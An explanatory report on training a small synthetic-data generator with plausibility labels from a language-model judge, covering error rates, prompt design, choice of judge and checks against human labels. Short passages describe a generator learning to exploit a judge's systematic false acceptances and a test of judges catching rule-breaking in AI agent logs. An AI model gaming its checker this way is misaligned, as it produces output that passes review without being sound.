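# Training a generator on plausibility labels from a language-model judge

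## What the method is and the terms it uses

Programs that generate synthetic data produce some impossible examples. One way to reduce their share is to have a large language model label a sample of the output as plausible or implausible, then train the program on those labels.

A transport planner who wants to simulate a city's traffic needs a list of residents, each with an age, an occupation and a household. Privacy rules and cost prevent the planner from getting the real list, so the planner fits a small program to a household survey and uses it to generate a million or ten million artificial residents. Most are plausible, but the program occasionally produces an implausible one, such as a ten-year-old lawyer.

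Such records are common enough to matter. *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2022) describes two neural-network programs of this type, both modified to suppress records of impossible people. Even so, 20.8% of one program's output and 11% of the other's contained combinations that nobody in the reference population had.

Deleting every combination of attributes that a survey lacks would remove impossible combinations, but also many that real people have. *A Large Language Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2025) treated about a million South Korean travel-survey records as a complete population and drew a 5% sample, which contained only 11.7% of the combinations in the whole. Researchers in this field therefore distinguish two kinds of missing combination, which *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population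 synthesis* (2019) defines with sets. A "sampling zero" exists in the population but not in the survey. A "structural zero", such as a ten-year-old lawyer, does not exist in the population at all. Both have a count of zero in the survey, so separating them takes other information. Knowledge of the world can provide it, and the text that language models train on contains a good deal of that knowledge.

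### The loop

The *generator* is the system being trained. A small generator that takes little compute to run, like the one here, is a *sampler*. The generator starts the loop by proposing items, say ten thousand records.

The *judge* is a language model prompted to say whether a record is plausible. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly, for a model that takes one or more candidates and returns a score, a ranking or a selection. Here the judge takes one record at a time and answers yes or no, and this answer is its *verdict*. A verdict used as a training label in place of a human one is a *pseudo-label*. The *accepted set* contains the records that received a yes.

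Then the generator trains on the verdicts. The simplest way is to fit it again to the accepted set alone, though other methods also learn from the rejections. Some designs add a *critic*, a small classifier that learns to predict plausibility labels and can score millions of records for very little. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, give the target of such training a compact form:

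P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) · A(x)

Here P_old(x) is the probability that the old generator produces record x, and A(x) is 1 if the judge accepts x and 0 otherwise. Rejected records get probability zero, and the probabilities of accepted records all scale up by the same factor so that they sum to 1. The proportions among accepted records therefore stay the same. If the old generator produced twice as many nurses as plumbers and the judge accepts all of both, the new generator will also produce twice as many, whatever the true ratio in the city.

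After training, the generator produces new samples, which need new verdicts because their mistakes may differ from the earlier ones. Finally, people check a random portion of the records under a written protocol. Their answers, called the *human reference labels*, measure how much the generator has improved by a standard other than the judge's. A careful user also collects some of these labels before training to check the judge's accuracy.

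Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, ran one pass of a similar loop on mathematics problems. They trained a checker on 200 problems with known answers, had a small language model attempt 100,000 more, and kept 2,911 attempts that the checker passed with high confidence. They then trained the small model on those attempts and the original 200 problems. Its accuracy reached 30.1%, compared with 26.6% after training on the 200 alone and 30.6% after training on 3,000 problems with known answers. The gain is encouraging but uncertain, because the test set had only 500 problems and each figure therefore has a sampling error of roughly two percentage points. Their checker was trained on labelled examples, whereas a judge, as this report uses the term, relies only on its prompt.

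### Why the language model does not do all the work

Lim and colleagues estimated that having OpenAI's GPT-4o write every record itself would cost about $1,075 for a million records, or about $9,400 for the 9.3 million residents of Seoul, at April 2025 rates. Their own small model, with 82 million parameters, produced a million records in under four hours on one consumer graphics card.

Having the language model check every record instead of writing it saves less than one might hope. If the instructions and the record together run to 400 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), one verdict costs a tenth of a cent at the GPT-4o input price that Lim and colleagues list, $2.50 per million tokens. A million verdicts cost $1,000, and a sample of ten thousand costs $10. For a single population of short records, many organisations would pay the $1,000. The case for training is stronger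 when the items are long, or when the generator has to run repeatedly inside another system, because filtering adds a cost and a delay for every new item.

Coverage is a separate problem that spending more money does not solve. Lim and colleagues gave GPT-4o a few example records and asked it to generate a population. They measured recall, the share of people in the reference population whose combination of attributes appears in the output.

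| Source of the records | Distinct combinations | Recall | Records whose combination exists in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the 5% sample | 30,837 | 56.4% | 100% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 40,666 | 50.2% | 84.6% |
| Small generator (variational autoencoder) | 331,747 | 81.5% | 73.6% |
| Small generator (adversarial network) | 263,925 | 80.8% | 81.4% |

GPT-4o produced fewer impossible people than either small generator, but it covered less of the population than copying the survey would have, because it repeatedly generated typical residents. Newer models may produce a wider range of people. With a small sampler, though, the operator can usually set the share of each age group directly instead of requesting it in a prompt that the model may not follow.

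A model that covers a population poorly when generating it can still serve as a judge, because judging a record requires only the knowledge relevant to that record, while generating a good population requires getting the whole spread of people right. Kato and colleagues argue more generally that a yes-or-no check is typically easier for a language model than producing a correct answer from scratch.

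A task can be hard for a language model even when the answer is a single word. *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (Slokom, Slokom and Kante, 2026) tested whether language models could classify twenty-row tables as real or synthetic. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, labeled 98.3% of the tables from one census dataset as real. On another dataset, which stores its categories as number codes, it labeled every table as synthetic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classified every table correctly in the conditions reported for the first dataset, with about a dozen tables per condition. This task differs from judging plausibility, because a synthetic table can consist entirely of people who could exist.

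### What counts as plausible

An item is *plausible* if it could occur in the setting described, even if rarely. Four related ideas are easy to confuse with plausibility, and a judge may label items by one of them instead.

A description can be plausible but false. A 34-year-old nurse with two children, for example, is a plausible resident of a street even if no such person lives there.

Logical validity is too weak a test of plausibility. A record describing a ten-year-old lawyer contains no logical contradiction, but it is implausible because of how legal training works. The definition mentions a setting because the same record may be plausible in a comic novel.

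In practice, the distinction between rare and implausible records causes the most trouble. An 81-year-old lawyer who still practises and lives with four grandchildren is rare but plausible. Even specialists draw this line in debatable places. *Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026) lists two examples of logically impossible people: a child with a driver's licence and "a young person in full retirement". The first does seem impossible, at least for a small child. But a large inheritance could let someone retire at 25, so the second is plausible under the definition used here.

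A record can be plausible without being desirable. Nobody would want a fifteen-year-old to leave school to sew in a garment factory, but a record of one who did is plausible because it could describe a real child in many cities.

Population researchers use the word "feasible" for much the same property, but they usually test it by looking up the combination in a large reference dataset. That test counts a possible person as impossible if nobody in the dataset has the same combination, so the error rates of 20.8% and 11% above are probably somewhat too high by the definition used here.

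### Four outcomes and three numbers

Plausible is the "positive" class throughout. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 of the sampler's records, 800 as plausible and 200 as implausible, and the judge then gives its verdicts:

| Human reference label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 760 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 800 |
| Implausible | 60 (false positives) | 140 (true negatives) | 200 |
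| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of plausible items that the judge accepts, 760 out of 800 or 0.95. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of implausible items that it accepts, 60 out of 200 or 0.30. Their difference is J, after the statistician W. J. Youden:

J = TPR − FPR = 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65

J measures how much information the judge's verdict carries about the true label. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "net discriminative power" of a checker. A perfect judge has a J of 1. At 0, the judge accepts plausible and implausible items at the same rate, so its verdicts carry no information. Below 0, its verdicts are misleading, and reversing them all would improve them.

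Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, does not show this. The judge in the table has an accuracy of 90%. A judge that accepted every record would have a J of 0 but an accuracy of 80%, which would rise to 95% if the generator improved until 95% of its records were plausible. Llama's verdicts on the first census dataset came close to this case.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example in which accuracy and J rank two judges differently. Among 1,000 items, 83 belonged to the class of interest. Judge A found 63 of them with 133 false alarms, and Judge B found 47 with 69 false alarms. B has the higher accuracy, at 0.90 against 0.85, but A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49.

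J weighs both kinds of error equally, so anyone who cares more about one kind has to look at both the TPR and the FPR. For example, a judge with a TPR of 0.65 and an FPR of 0 has the same J as the one in the table. It would accept no implausible examples, such as child lawyers, but would reject 35% of the real examples from the city.

The rates also don't show which items the judge gets wrong. For training, the distinction that matters is the one Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* between kinds of error. A *random error* is a wrong verdict that does not depend on the item's features once its true label is fixed, as when the judge rejects one in twenty plausible records at random. A *systematic error* is tied to a feature and so recurs on similar items, as when the judge rejects every widow under 25. An *exploitable error* is a systematic false acceptance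 that the generator can learn to produce. Suppose the judge accepts any occupation that a parent in the household shares. It then accepts a ten-year-old lawyer whose mother is a lawyer, and a generator trained on its verdicts can learn to produce more records like that one. As the generator produces more of them, the FPR rises, although the judge has not changed. A measured TPR or FPR therefore describes the judge on one generator's output at one time.

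### Where the idea comes from

Training on a model's own labels predates today's language models. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) notes self-training methods from as early as 1995 and credits Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, with the first use of pseudo-labels in deep learning for vision. Lee worked on semi-supervised learning, where only a few examples have labels. The network predicts a class for each unlabelled image, and training treats the most probable class as the true one. With 600 labelled images of handwritten digits, this cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. The method described here also uses machine labels in place of human ones, but the labels come from a separate model, and the model trained on them learns to generate rather than classify.

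The method's pairing of a producer with a checker comes from generative adversarial networks. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a design in which a generator learns to fool a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a sample came from the training data and not from the generator. The discriminator learns from real data and keeps learning as the generator changes. A prompted judge needs no real records, so it can accept a kind of person whom the survey missed, but it doesn't keep learning, so it can't correct itself when the generator finds implausible records that it accepts. In theory, adversarial training finishes when the generator matches the real distribution, including its frequencies, and the discriminator assigns every sample a probability of one half. A judge that assesses single records does not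 push the generator towards the right frequencies.

West and colleagues came closer to the present method in 2021. They used GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, to write about 6.5 million statements of everyday cause and effect, at an estimated cost of a tenth of a cent each, compared with six cents for human-written ones. They filtered the statements with a critic trained on human judgements, then trained a model a hundredth of GPT-3's size on the rest. The smaller model produced more accurate statements than GPT-3. The present method replaces the human judgements with those of a prompted language model.

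That replacement became prominent with AI feedback. Developers had been training chat assistants on human comparisons between answers. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but had a language model make the harmlessness comparisons by answering multiple-choice questions. A preference model trained on both sets of labels then supplied the reward for training the assistant. The labelling model corresponds to the judge and the preference model to the critic. However, the labelling model compares answers, while a plausibility judge assesses each item on its own. The labelling model also assesses harm, which a plausibility judge has to ignore if the fifteen-year-old in the garment factory is to stay in the data.

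## Asking a language model for a plausibility label

A judge's prompt largely determines whether harm, rarity and the other things people confuse with plausibility affect its labels. The prompt states the criterion, gives background information and specifies the form of the answer. Its writer also has to decide which model to use and how many times to ask it about each record.

### The written criterion

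The shortest prompt would be "Is this record realistic?", but it doesn't tell the judge what "realistic" means, and people interpret such a vague question very differently. In *Generation and annotation of item usage scenarios in e-commerce*, Hagiri, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 2,925 scenarios for household products, such as using a lap blanket to keep warm in an air-conditioned office. Fifteen students and faculty members marked the scenarios they thought unlikely, with three people judging each one.

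| Annotators who marked the scenario | Scenarios | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,426 | 82.9% |
| One | 410 | 14.0% |
| Two | 82 | 2.8% |
| All three | 7 | 0.2% |

The most lenient annotator marked 2.38% of scenarios as implausible and the strictest marked 21.5%. The annotators worked in five groups on different products, which may explain some of that gap but hardly a ninefold difference. The overall share of plausible scenarios also depends on how the annotators' labels are combined. It is 82.9% if all three people who judged a scenario must accept it, and 97% if two are enough.

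Part of the disagreement probably arose because a single mark covered two criteria, whether the scenario was realistic and whether it used the product appropriately. When Hagiri and colleagues reviewed the 89 scenarios that at least two people had marked, they classed only eight as unrealistic. Their example is a hair-removal party at home, which they call rarely practised. That scenario is plausible under the definition used here, since somebody could host such a party.

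A judge's prompt should therefore ask whether the person *could* exist, and add that rarity is no reason to reject. It should also avoid the words "valid" and "logical", because language models mix up logic and content. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions were true ("some dogs are canines") and half false ("some dogs are cats"). "Plausible" in their title means true, which is narrower than the sense used here. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave these shares of correct answers when it replied without reasoning first:

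| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Their measure of the mix-up averages the two gaps in accuracy:

½ × [(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348

A score of 0 would mean that the truth of the conclusion made no difference. Reasoning step by step cut the score to 0.096, and for the newer Qwen3-14B from 0.213 to 0.014. Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that they could flip a model's verdicts on validity by adding the internal signal that separates true statements from false ones, and flip its verdicts on truth by adding the signal for validity. A judge asked whether a record is "logically valid" may therefore base its answer partly on whether the record seems true.

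Adding detail to the criterion can change the kind of errors a judge makes without making it much more accurate. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, under prompts of three lengths. The judges were given the correct answers, which makes this easier than judging plausibility, and they averaged 96.5% accuracy. Prompt length hardly affected accuracy, but false acceptances fell from 81.3% of the errors under the shortest prompt to 52.4% under the longest, which had explicit principles, a procedure and more examples. At 21 errors per 600 answers, false acceptances fell from about 17 to 11, while false rejections rose from about 4 to 10. If plausibility judges behave the same way, a long list of reasons to reject will make them wrongly reject some real kinds of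 people, so it is better to use the extra detail to describe what to keep.

### The context

The prompt needs to give the place, the year and the meaning of each field. Llama's uniform verdicts on the number-coded tables suggest that number codes can make the labels unreliable. The prompt also needs to define terms such as "child", because a 22-year-old can have a twelve-year-old child if stepchildren count.

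The setting can also affect how steady the verdicts are. In *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) described simulated traffic, the road and the weather to three models and asked whether each scenario was realistic. The scenarios came from a dataset built under realism constraints, and all were presumed to be realistic. GPT-5 judged 61% of them realistic, Mistral Small 3.2 74% and Llama 4 Maverick 80%. The tool also slightly changes details such as a vehicle's position, repeats the question, and scores the steadiness of the answers from −5 to 20. GPT-5 scored 16.87 on one road and 7.16 on another, and 13.39 on sunny days against 8.66 on rainy nights. Mistral's scores varied less with the weather, from 11.86 to 13.73.

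The traffic itself may have differed between roads, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the description. They are still a good reason to measure a judge separately in each setting where it will be used. The test also included no unrealistic scenarios, so a model that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

### One record or a pair

Asking a judge which of two records is more plausible produces poor plausibility labels. The judge will pick a 34-year-old nurse over an 81-year-old lawyer, although both could exist, and it has to pick one of a ten-year-old lawyer and a ten-year-old surgeon, although neither is plausible. A generator trained on these comparisons learns to produce typical people. Comparisons do have two advantages: the judge doesn't need a threshold for plausibility, and some training methods require them.

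Early judges were also poor at fine comparisons. In *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024) had such models rate the plausibility of sentences from 1 to 7, so that psychologists would not have to recruit people to do it. On one set of simple sentences, GPT-3.5's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.79, but the differences between its ratings for paired sentences correlated with the human differences at only 0.31.

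Putting twenty records in one prompt saves money because they share the instructions, but it reintroduces comparison between records. An unusual resident may seem less plausible in a list of nurses and teachers. Pairs are more useful for diagnosis. If the judge is given two copies of a record that differ in one field, in separate prompts, any change in the verdict comes from that field or from chance.

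### Yes or no, a score, or three labels

With a score, unlike a yes or no, the operator can move the cut-off later to trade false acceptances against false rejections without collecting new verdicts. A cut-off also works well for removing blatantly implausible sentences. In the 2024 study, GPT-4's ratings were good at filtering out implausible sentences on two of the three datasets that contained them.

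The problem is that a score tends to measure how common an event is. One example in Amouyal and colleagues' prompts gives 2 out of 7 to a sentence about a firefighter who went to the moon, because people rarely go there. Another gives 4 to a sentence about a prison guard who robs a bank. A cut-off of 5, which one of the earlier human studies used, would remove both sentences, even though both events could happen.

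Scores also depend on the rating scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the scale alone could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points on a range from 1 to 7, mostly because of a scale from −3 to 3. Their finer scales, such as 0 to 100, came closest to human ratings, whereas *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports the best agreement on a scale of 0 to 5. Anyone who uses a score has to set the cut-off with human labels for the same scale and prompt.

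The raw probability that a language model assigns to a description cannot serve as a plausibility label. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested these probabilities in 35 models that had no training as assistants. Many of the models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from "the brake" than from "the explorer", apparently because brakes have more to do with cars. On the hardest pairs of this type, no model did better than chance, and larger models often did worse. These results are only weak evidence about the verdicts a model gives when asked a question.

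*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts events into four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. Under the definition used here, the first two are plausible and the last two are not. A likelihood scale blurs such distinctions at its low end. In the *Shades of Zero* (2025) experiments, people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but rated both as having almost no chance of happening.

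*Persona-Based Synthetic Data Generation Using Multi-Stage Conditioning with Large Language Models* (Inoshita and Harada, 2025) describes PersonaGen, a system that invents people and then writes emotional texts in their voices. The system draws an age, gender, occupation and personality type from real-world frequencies, with a rule that bars combinations such as an elementary school student who is a lawyer. A language model then labels each remaining persona "natural", "rare but plausible" or "implausible", and the system keeps the first two. It runs a similar check after adding education, family, religion and income, and again after adding a situation and a writing style.

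If the judge is asked a bare yes-or-no question about the 81-year-old lawyer who lives with four grandchildren, it can flag him as odd only by answering "no". With three labels it can call him rare, which the program converts to "yes", so the generator still receives a binary verdict. The judge may also give the middle label to records that ought to fail, which would raise the FPR, so that label is the first place for people to check. How well this works in PersonaGen is unknown, because Inoshita and Harada report no counts for the three labels, no comparison with a yes-or-no prompt and no human check of the labels.

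### One question or several

Of the 89 scenarios that annotators rejected in the item-usage study, 35 misused the product and 21 did not describe its use at all. A single mark hid this difference, but separate yes-or-no checks show which fault the generator has. Ordinary code can handle the checks that have no exceptions. *ProfileFoundry* (2026) describes a generator of fictional profiles that does this with age-based rules, which block contradictions but deliberately allow unlikely cases such as an 18-year-old graduate. It also warns that links between education, occupation and salary can encode stereotypes, so those links are bad candidates for hard rules.

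False rejections add up across checks, though. If each of five checks independently fails 3% of plausible records, and a record has to pass all five, the judge wrongly rejects about 14% of plausible records (1 − 0.97⁵). Narrow checks can also miss a conflict among three fields. A person could plausibly be 25 and a doctor, 25 and have spent six years in prison, or a doctor who has spent six years in prison, but the three together are hardly plausible, so at least one question has to cover the whole record.

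If several judges answer several checks, some will be stricter than others. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, correct for this when they score chatbot answers, with a model in which

log-odds of a yes = quality − judge's severity − difficulty of the check − complexity of the question

A "no" from a severe judge is then given less weight. This method is probably more complex than necessary for a few thousand short records.

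### An "unclear" option

Some cases divide people about evenly. In data that Lepori and colleagues analysed, everyone thought a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% thought five days was possible, and 5% thought five years was. An "unclear" option lets the judge mark such cases, which a forced yes or no would hide.

But a cautious judge can label every unusual record "unclear". If the operator then drops the unclear records, the generator loses the rare people the third label was meant to keep, and some groups will lose more than others. It is safer to reserve "unclear" for records with a missing, unreadable or ambiguous field, and to send those records for repair or human review.

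### An example prompt

The prompt below applies these choices to the planner's artificial residents, with Manchester as the city.

> The record at the end describes one artificial resident of Manchester, England, in 2025. Decide whether such a person could exist there. Someone who could exist is plausible, however rare. Illegal or unhappy situations can be plausible too.
>
> **Fields.** "Occupation" is the person's current main job, or "retired", "student" or "none". "Child" means anyone under 18 to whom the person is a parent, step-parent or guardian.
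>
> **Questions.** Answer each with yes, no or unclear, and explain your answer in one sentence.
> 1. Could someone of this age have this occupation?
> 2. Could someone of this age live in this household?
> 3. Could all the details be true of one person?
>
> **Label.** Then choose one.
> COMMON: the person could exist, and many residents are similar.
> RARE: the person could exist, but few residents are similar.
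> IMPLAUSIBLE: no such person could exist. Explain why.
> UNCLEAR: a field is missing, unreadable or ambiguous.
>
> If ordinary circumstances could produce the record, do not choose IMPLAUSIBLE.
>
> **Examples.** Age 25, retired, lives alone: RARE, because a large inheritance would explain it. Age 6, bus driver, lives with parents: IMPLAUSIBLE, because bus drivers must be adults.
>
> **Record.** Age 81, lawyer, lives with four grandchildren.

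COMMON and RARE count as a yes, and IMPLAUSIBLE counts as a no. The table gives the correct labels under the instructions, worked out by hand. A particular model may give different ones.

| Record | Label | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 34, nurse, lives with husband and two children | COMMON | Nothing unusual | Yes |
| Age 81, lawyer, lives with four grandchildren | RARE | Some lawyers never retire, and some grandparents raise grandchildren | Yes |
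| Age 10, lawyer, lives with mother, a lawyer | IMPLAUSIBLE | Nobody finishes legal training by ten | No |
| Age 22, shop assistant, lives with partner aged 35 and child aged 12 | RARE | The child can be the partner's | Yes |
| Age 43, occupation "2211", lives alone | UNCLEAR | The prompt does not explain the code | None until someone repairs the field |

The first question leaves out the mother's job so that the judge can't accept an occupation just because a parent shares it. The line about ordinary circumstances helps keep the judge from rejecting people who are rare but plausible. It also risks false acceptances, because a fluent model can invent a story for almost any record, even a child prodigy's. If people checking the RARE labels find too many false acceptances, that line is the one to tighten.

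The prompt has the judge write a sentence of explanation before each label because reasoning helped so much in the validity experiment. Long reasoning may waste money, since Vaugrante and Hagendorff found no significant difference in accuracy or in the balance of errors between low and medium reasoning effort. However, their judges had an answer key, which a plausibility judge lacks.

### Repeated queries

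Asking the judge three times and taking the majority answer removes some random error. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of plausible records at random, and its answers are independent, the majority wrongly rejects 0.7% of them (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). At the prices in the previous section, labeling ten thousand records this way costs $30 instead of $10.

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly does not correct its systematic errors. If a judge rejects every widow under 25, asking it about one three times will produce three rejections, and the agreement will look like confidence. Amouyal and colleagues collected 20 ratings per sentence from each model. They used a setting that makes the output of OpenAI's models more random, but those models' ratings still varied far less than ratings from different people, so 20 answers from one model are no substitute for answers from 20 annotators.

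Making small changes to the record, as in the driving tool, tests more than repetition does. Changing the lawyer's age from 81 to 82, or listing his household before his occupation, should not change the verdict. Some small changes do matter, such as changing a bus driver's age from 17 to 18.

### Which model judges

Very small models are a poor choice of judge. Lepori and colleagues studied how models represent the four categories internally and found that those with fewer than two billion parameters were markedly worse than larger ones at telling the categories apart. They also found that the distinction between improbable and impossible, which a plausibility judge depends on, was the last that models learned.

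Among capable models, accuracy is a weak guide for choosing a judge. In the exam-answer test, all 60 judge designs scored between 92.7% and 98.3%. But on questions where nearly all of them agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all false rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false acceptances. Changing the model made more difference than changing the prompt. On the 47 most ambiguous answers, two judges that differed only in their model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

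Gemini may have been lenient because another Gemini model had written the answers. This matters when the generator is also a language model. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had four models rewrite news items, film reviews and sentence pairs so that the correct category changed, for instance from a positive review to a negative one. Fifteen judge models decided which rewrites had succeeded, and 90 people labeled a sample. The researchers then ranked the judges by how close the success rates they gave were to the human ones, with lower ranks meaning a closer match.

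Judges from a different model family than the generator, with no training on the dataset, had the best average rank, at 4.15. Judges that shared the generator's architecture but were trained on a stronger model's output averaged 5.58. Judges from a different family that were trained on the dataset averaged 5.86, although they were generally the best at ordinary classification. Independence may not fully explain the ranking, because the best group had only three models, two of them large (Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro).

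Even the best judges missed the human success rate by 22.78 percentage points on average. Some of that gap may be human error, because people accepted every rewrite of the sentence pairs, and Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. The task also differs from judging plausibility, so the number doesn't carry over, though the advice probably does. A planner whose sampler is a small statistical program doesn't need to worry about the judge being related to it, but one who fine-tunes a small Llama model should look for a judge from another developer.

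The evidence on pooling several judges is mixed. Averaging three models cut the deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37% in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating tasks, but a majority vote of all the judges in *Truth or Twist?* did not reliably help, because it included the poor ones. Using two or three good models from different developers seems sensible. They need not judge every record. The planner can run them on a pilot batch of a few hundred and have people first review the records on which the models disagree.

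## Testing the judge against human labels

Reviewing the records on which two judges disagree helps improve a prompt, but it can't show how often a judge is wrong, because it misses the mistakes that both judges make. To measure a judge's error rate, people have to label a sample of the generator's output before the generator trains on any verdicts.

### Running the test

The planner first fixes the judge's model and prompt. Records used to tune the prompt have to stay out of the test, because the planner will have reworded the prompt until the judge labeled them correctly. The test records come from the sampler's current output, since the false positive rate depends on the mistakes the sampler makes now.

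Three people then label every record independently, using the definitions in the judge's prompt. They don't see the judge's verdicts, which could sway them. They also don't know where each record came from, so the planner can mix in a few dozen real survey records to check the annotators' accuracy. Real people are plausible by definition, so an annotator who rejects a real record has made a mistake, unless the survey contains a coding error. At half a minute per label, 400 records take the three annotators ten hours in total.

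Next, the planner checks how well the annotators agree with one another, because no judge can match people who contradict each other. Only then does the planner compare the verdicts with the majority label and calculate the TPR and the FPR, each with a 95% interval. Wilson's formula gives sensible intervals even for small samples:

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

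Here p is the share of records the judge accepted. For the TPR, n is the number of plausible records in the sample, and for the FPR, n is the number of implausible ones.

### Why agreement misleads

Agreement with the human labels is the same thing as accuracy, so a judge that accepts everything scores 95% if 5% of the records are implausible. Cohen's kappa, a common alternative to raw agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

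κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o. The chance agreement, p_e, is what two raters would reach if each kept their own share of yeses but assigned them at random. For the judge that accepts everything, p_e is 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, the same as p_o, so kappa is zero.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of records that are plausible. A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30 has a kappa of 0.68 if 80% of the records are plausible, 0.50 if 95% are, and 0.20 if 99% are. Its J is 0.65 in all three cases. A planner who tracked kappa while the sampler improved would mistakenly think that the judge was getting worse.

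The TPR and FPR avoid this problem, but the FPR is hard to measure when implausible records are rare. A random sample of 200 records would contain about 10 implausible ones. If the judge accepts 3 of them, the FPR is 30%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 60%. If it accepts 181 of the 190 plausible records, the 95% interval for the TPR is only 91% to 97%. The planner would know that the judge rarely rejects plausible records, but very little about how often it accepts implausible ones. With 100 implausible records and the same FPR, the interval would narrow to 22% to 40%, but a random sample would need about 2,000 records to contain that many.

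Small samples can also make judges look more different than they are. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe a tool from the research organisation RAND for testing judges. In one test, they altered 16 logs of AI systems at work so that each log broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations, and three other models caught 14 each. The intervals for these detection rates, 44% to 86% and 64% to 97%, overlap widely, so the test doesn't show a clear difference.

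### Sampling by verdict

The planner can use stratified sampling, drawing one sample from the records that the judge accepted and another from those it rejected, instead of sampling at random from the whole batch. Each labelled record then needs a weight equal to the number of records it stands for. In this made-up example, the judge has accepted 9,200 of 10,000 records.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
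|---|---|---|
| Records in the batch | 9,200 | 800 |
| Records that people label | 200 | 200 |
| Weight of each label | 46 | 4 |
| Implausible records found | 4 | 80 |
| Estimated implausible records in the batch | 184 | 320 |
| Estimated plausible records in the batch | 9,016 | 480 |

The FPR is 184 / (184 + 320), or 37%, and the TPR is 9,016 / (9,016 + 480), or 95%. Without the weights, the planner would get an FPR of 5% (4 of 84) and a TPR of 62% (196 of 316), both far too low.

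An equal split measures the TPR well. The standard error is 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a random sample of 400, because the rejected pile contains all the false rejections and people look at a quarter of it. For the FPR, the equal split is slightly worse than a random sample, with a standard error of 12 points instead of 11. The false acceptances are all in the large accepted pile, and the estimate depends on the four that people happened to find there. Moving labels to that pile helps only a little, since even the best division in this example, about 340 accepted records and 60 rejected ones, has a standard error of 9.5 points.

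To do much better, the planner needs a clue about which accepted records are wrong, such as a RARE label or a rejection by a second judge. If most false acceptances are in the RARE pile, sampling that pile heavily will find more of them with the same amount of labeling. The COMMON pile still needs labels, though. If people check 200 COMMON records and find nothing wrong, the true share of implausible records there could still be almost 2%, or about 145 records in a pile of 7,700.

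### What judges miss

A judge can be much better at accepting valid output than at rejecting invalid output. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and all 14 then judged whether the feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback when judging, but also over 75% of the invalid feedback.

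A judge with exactly those rates would have a J of only 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but had the lowest TPR, 83.8%, which gives it a J of 0.37.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. All 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback, and only 2% was caught by all 14. If each model had independently missed 75%, all 14 would have missed the same item about 1.8% of the time (0.75¹⁴). Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that a record is plausible, and adding more judges can't replace human labels.

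Voting helped somewhat. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while a rule that rejected an item whenever four models objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. But Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

They got more out of the human labels by using them to correct the judges' totals. If g is the true share of valid items, a judge should accept this share of all items:

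share accepted = g × TPR + (1 − g) × FPR

Given the two measured rates, we can solve the equation for g. Jain and colleagues fitted a version of it to all 14 judges at once. With human labels for five of the six models, their estimate for the sixth was off by about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the best voting rule. The method assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every generator.

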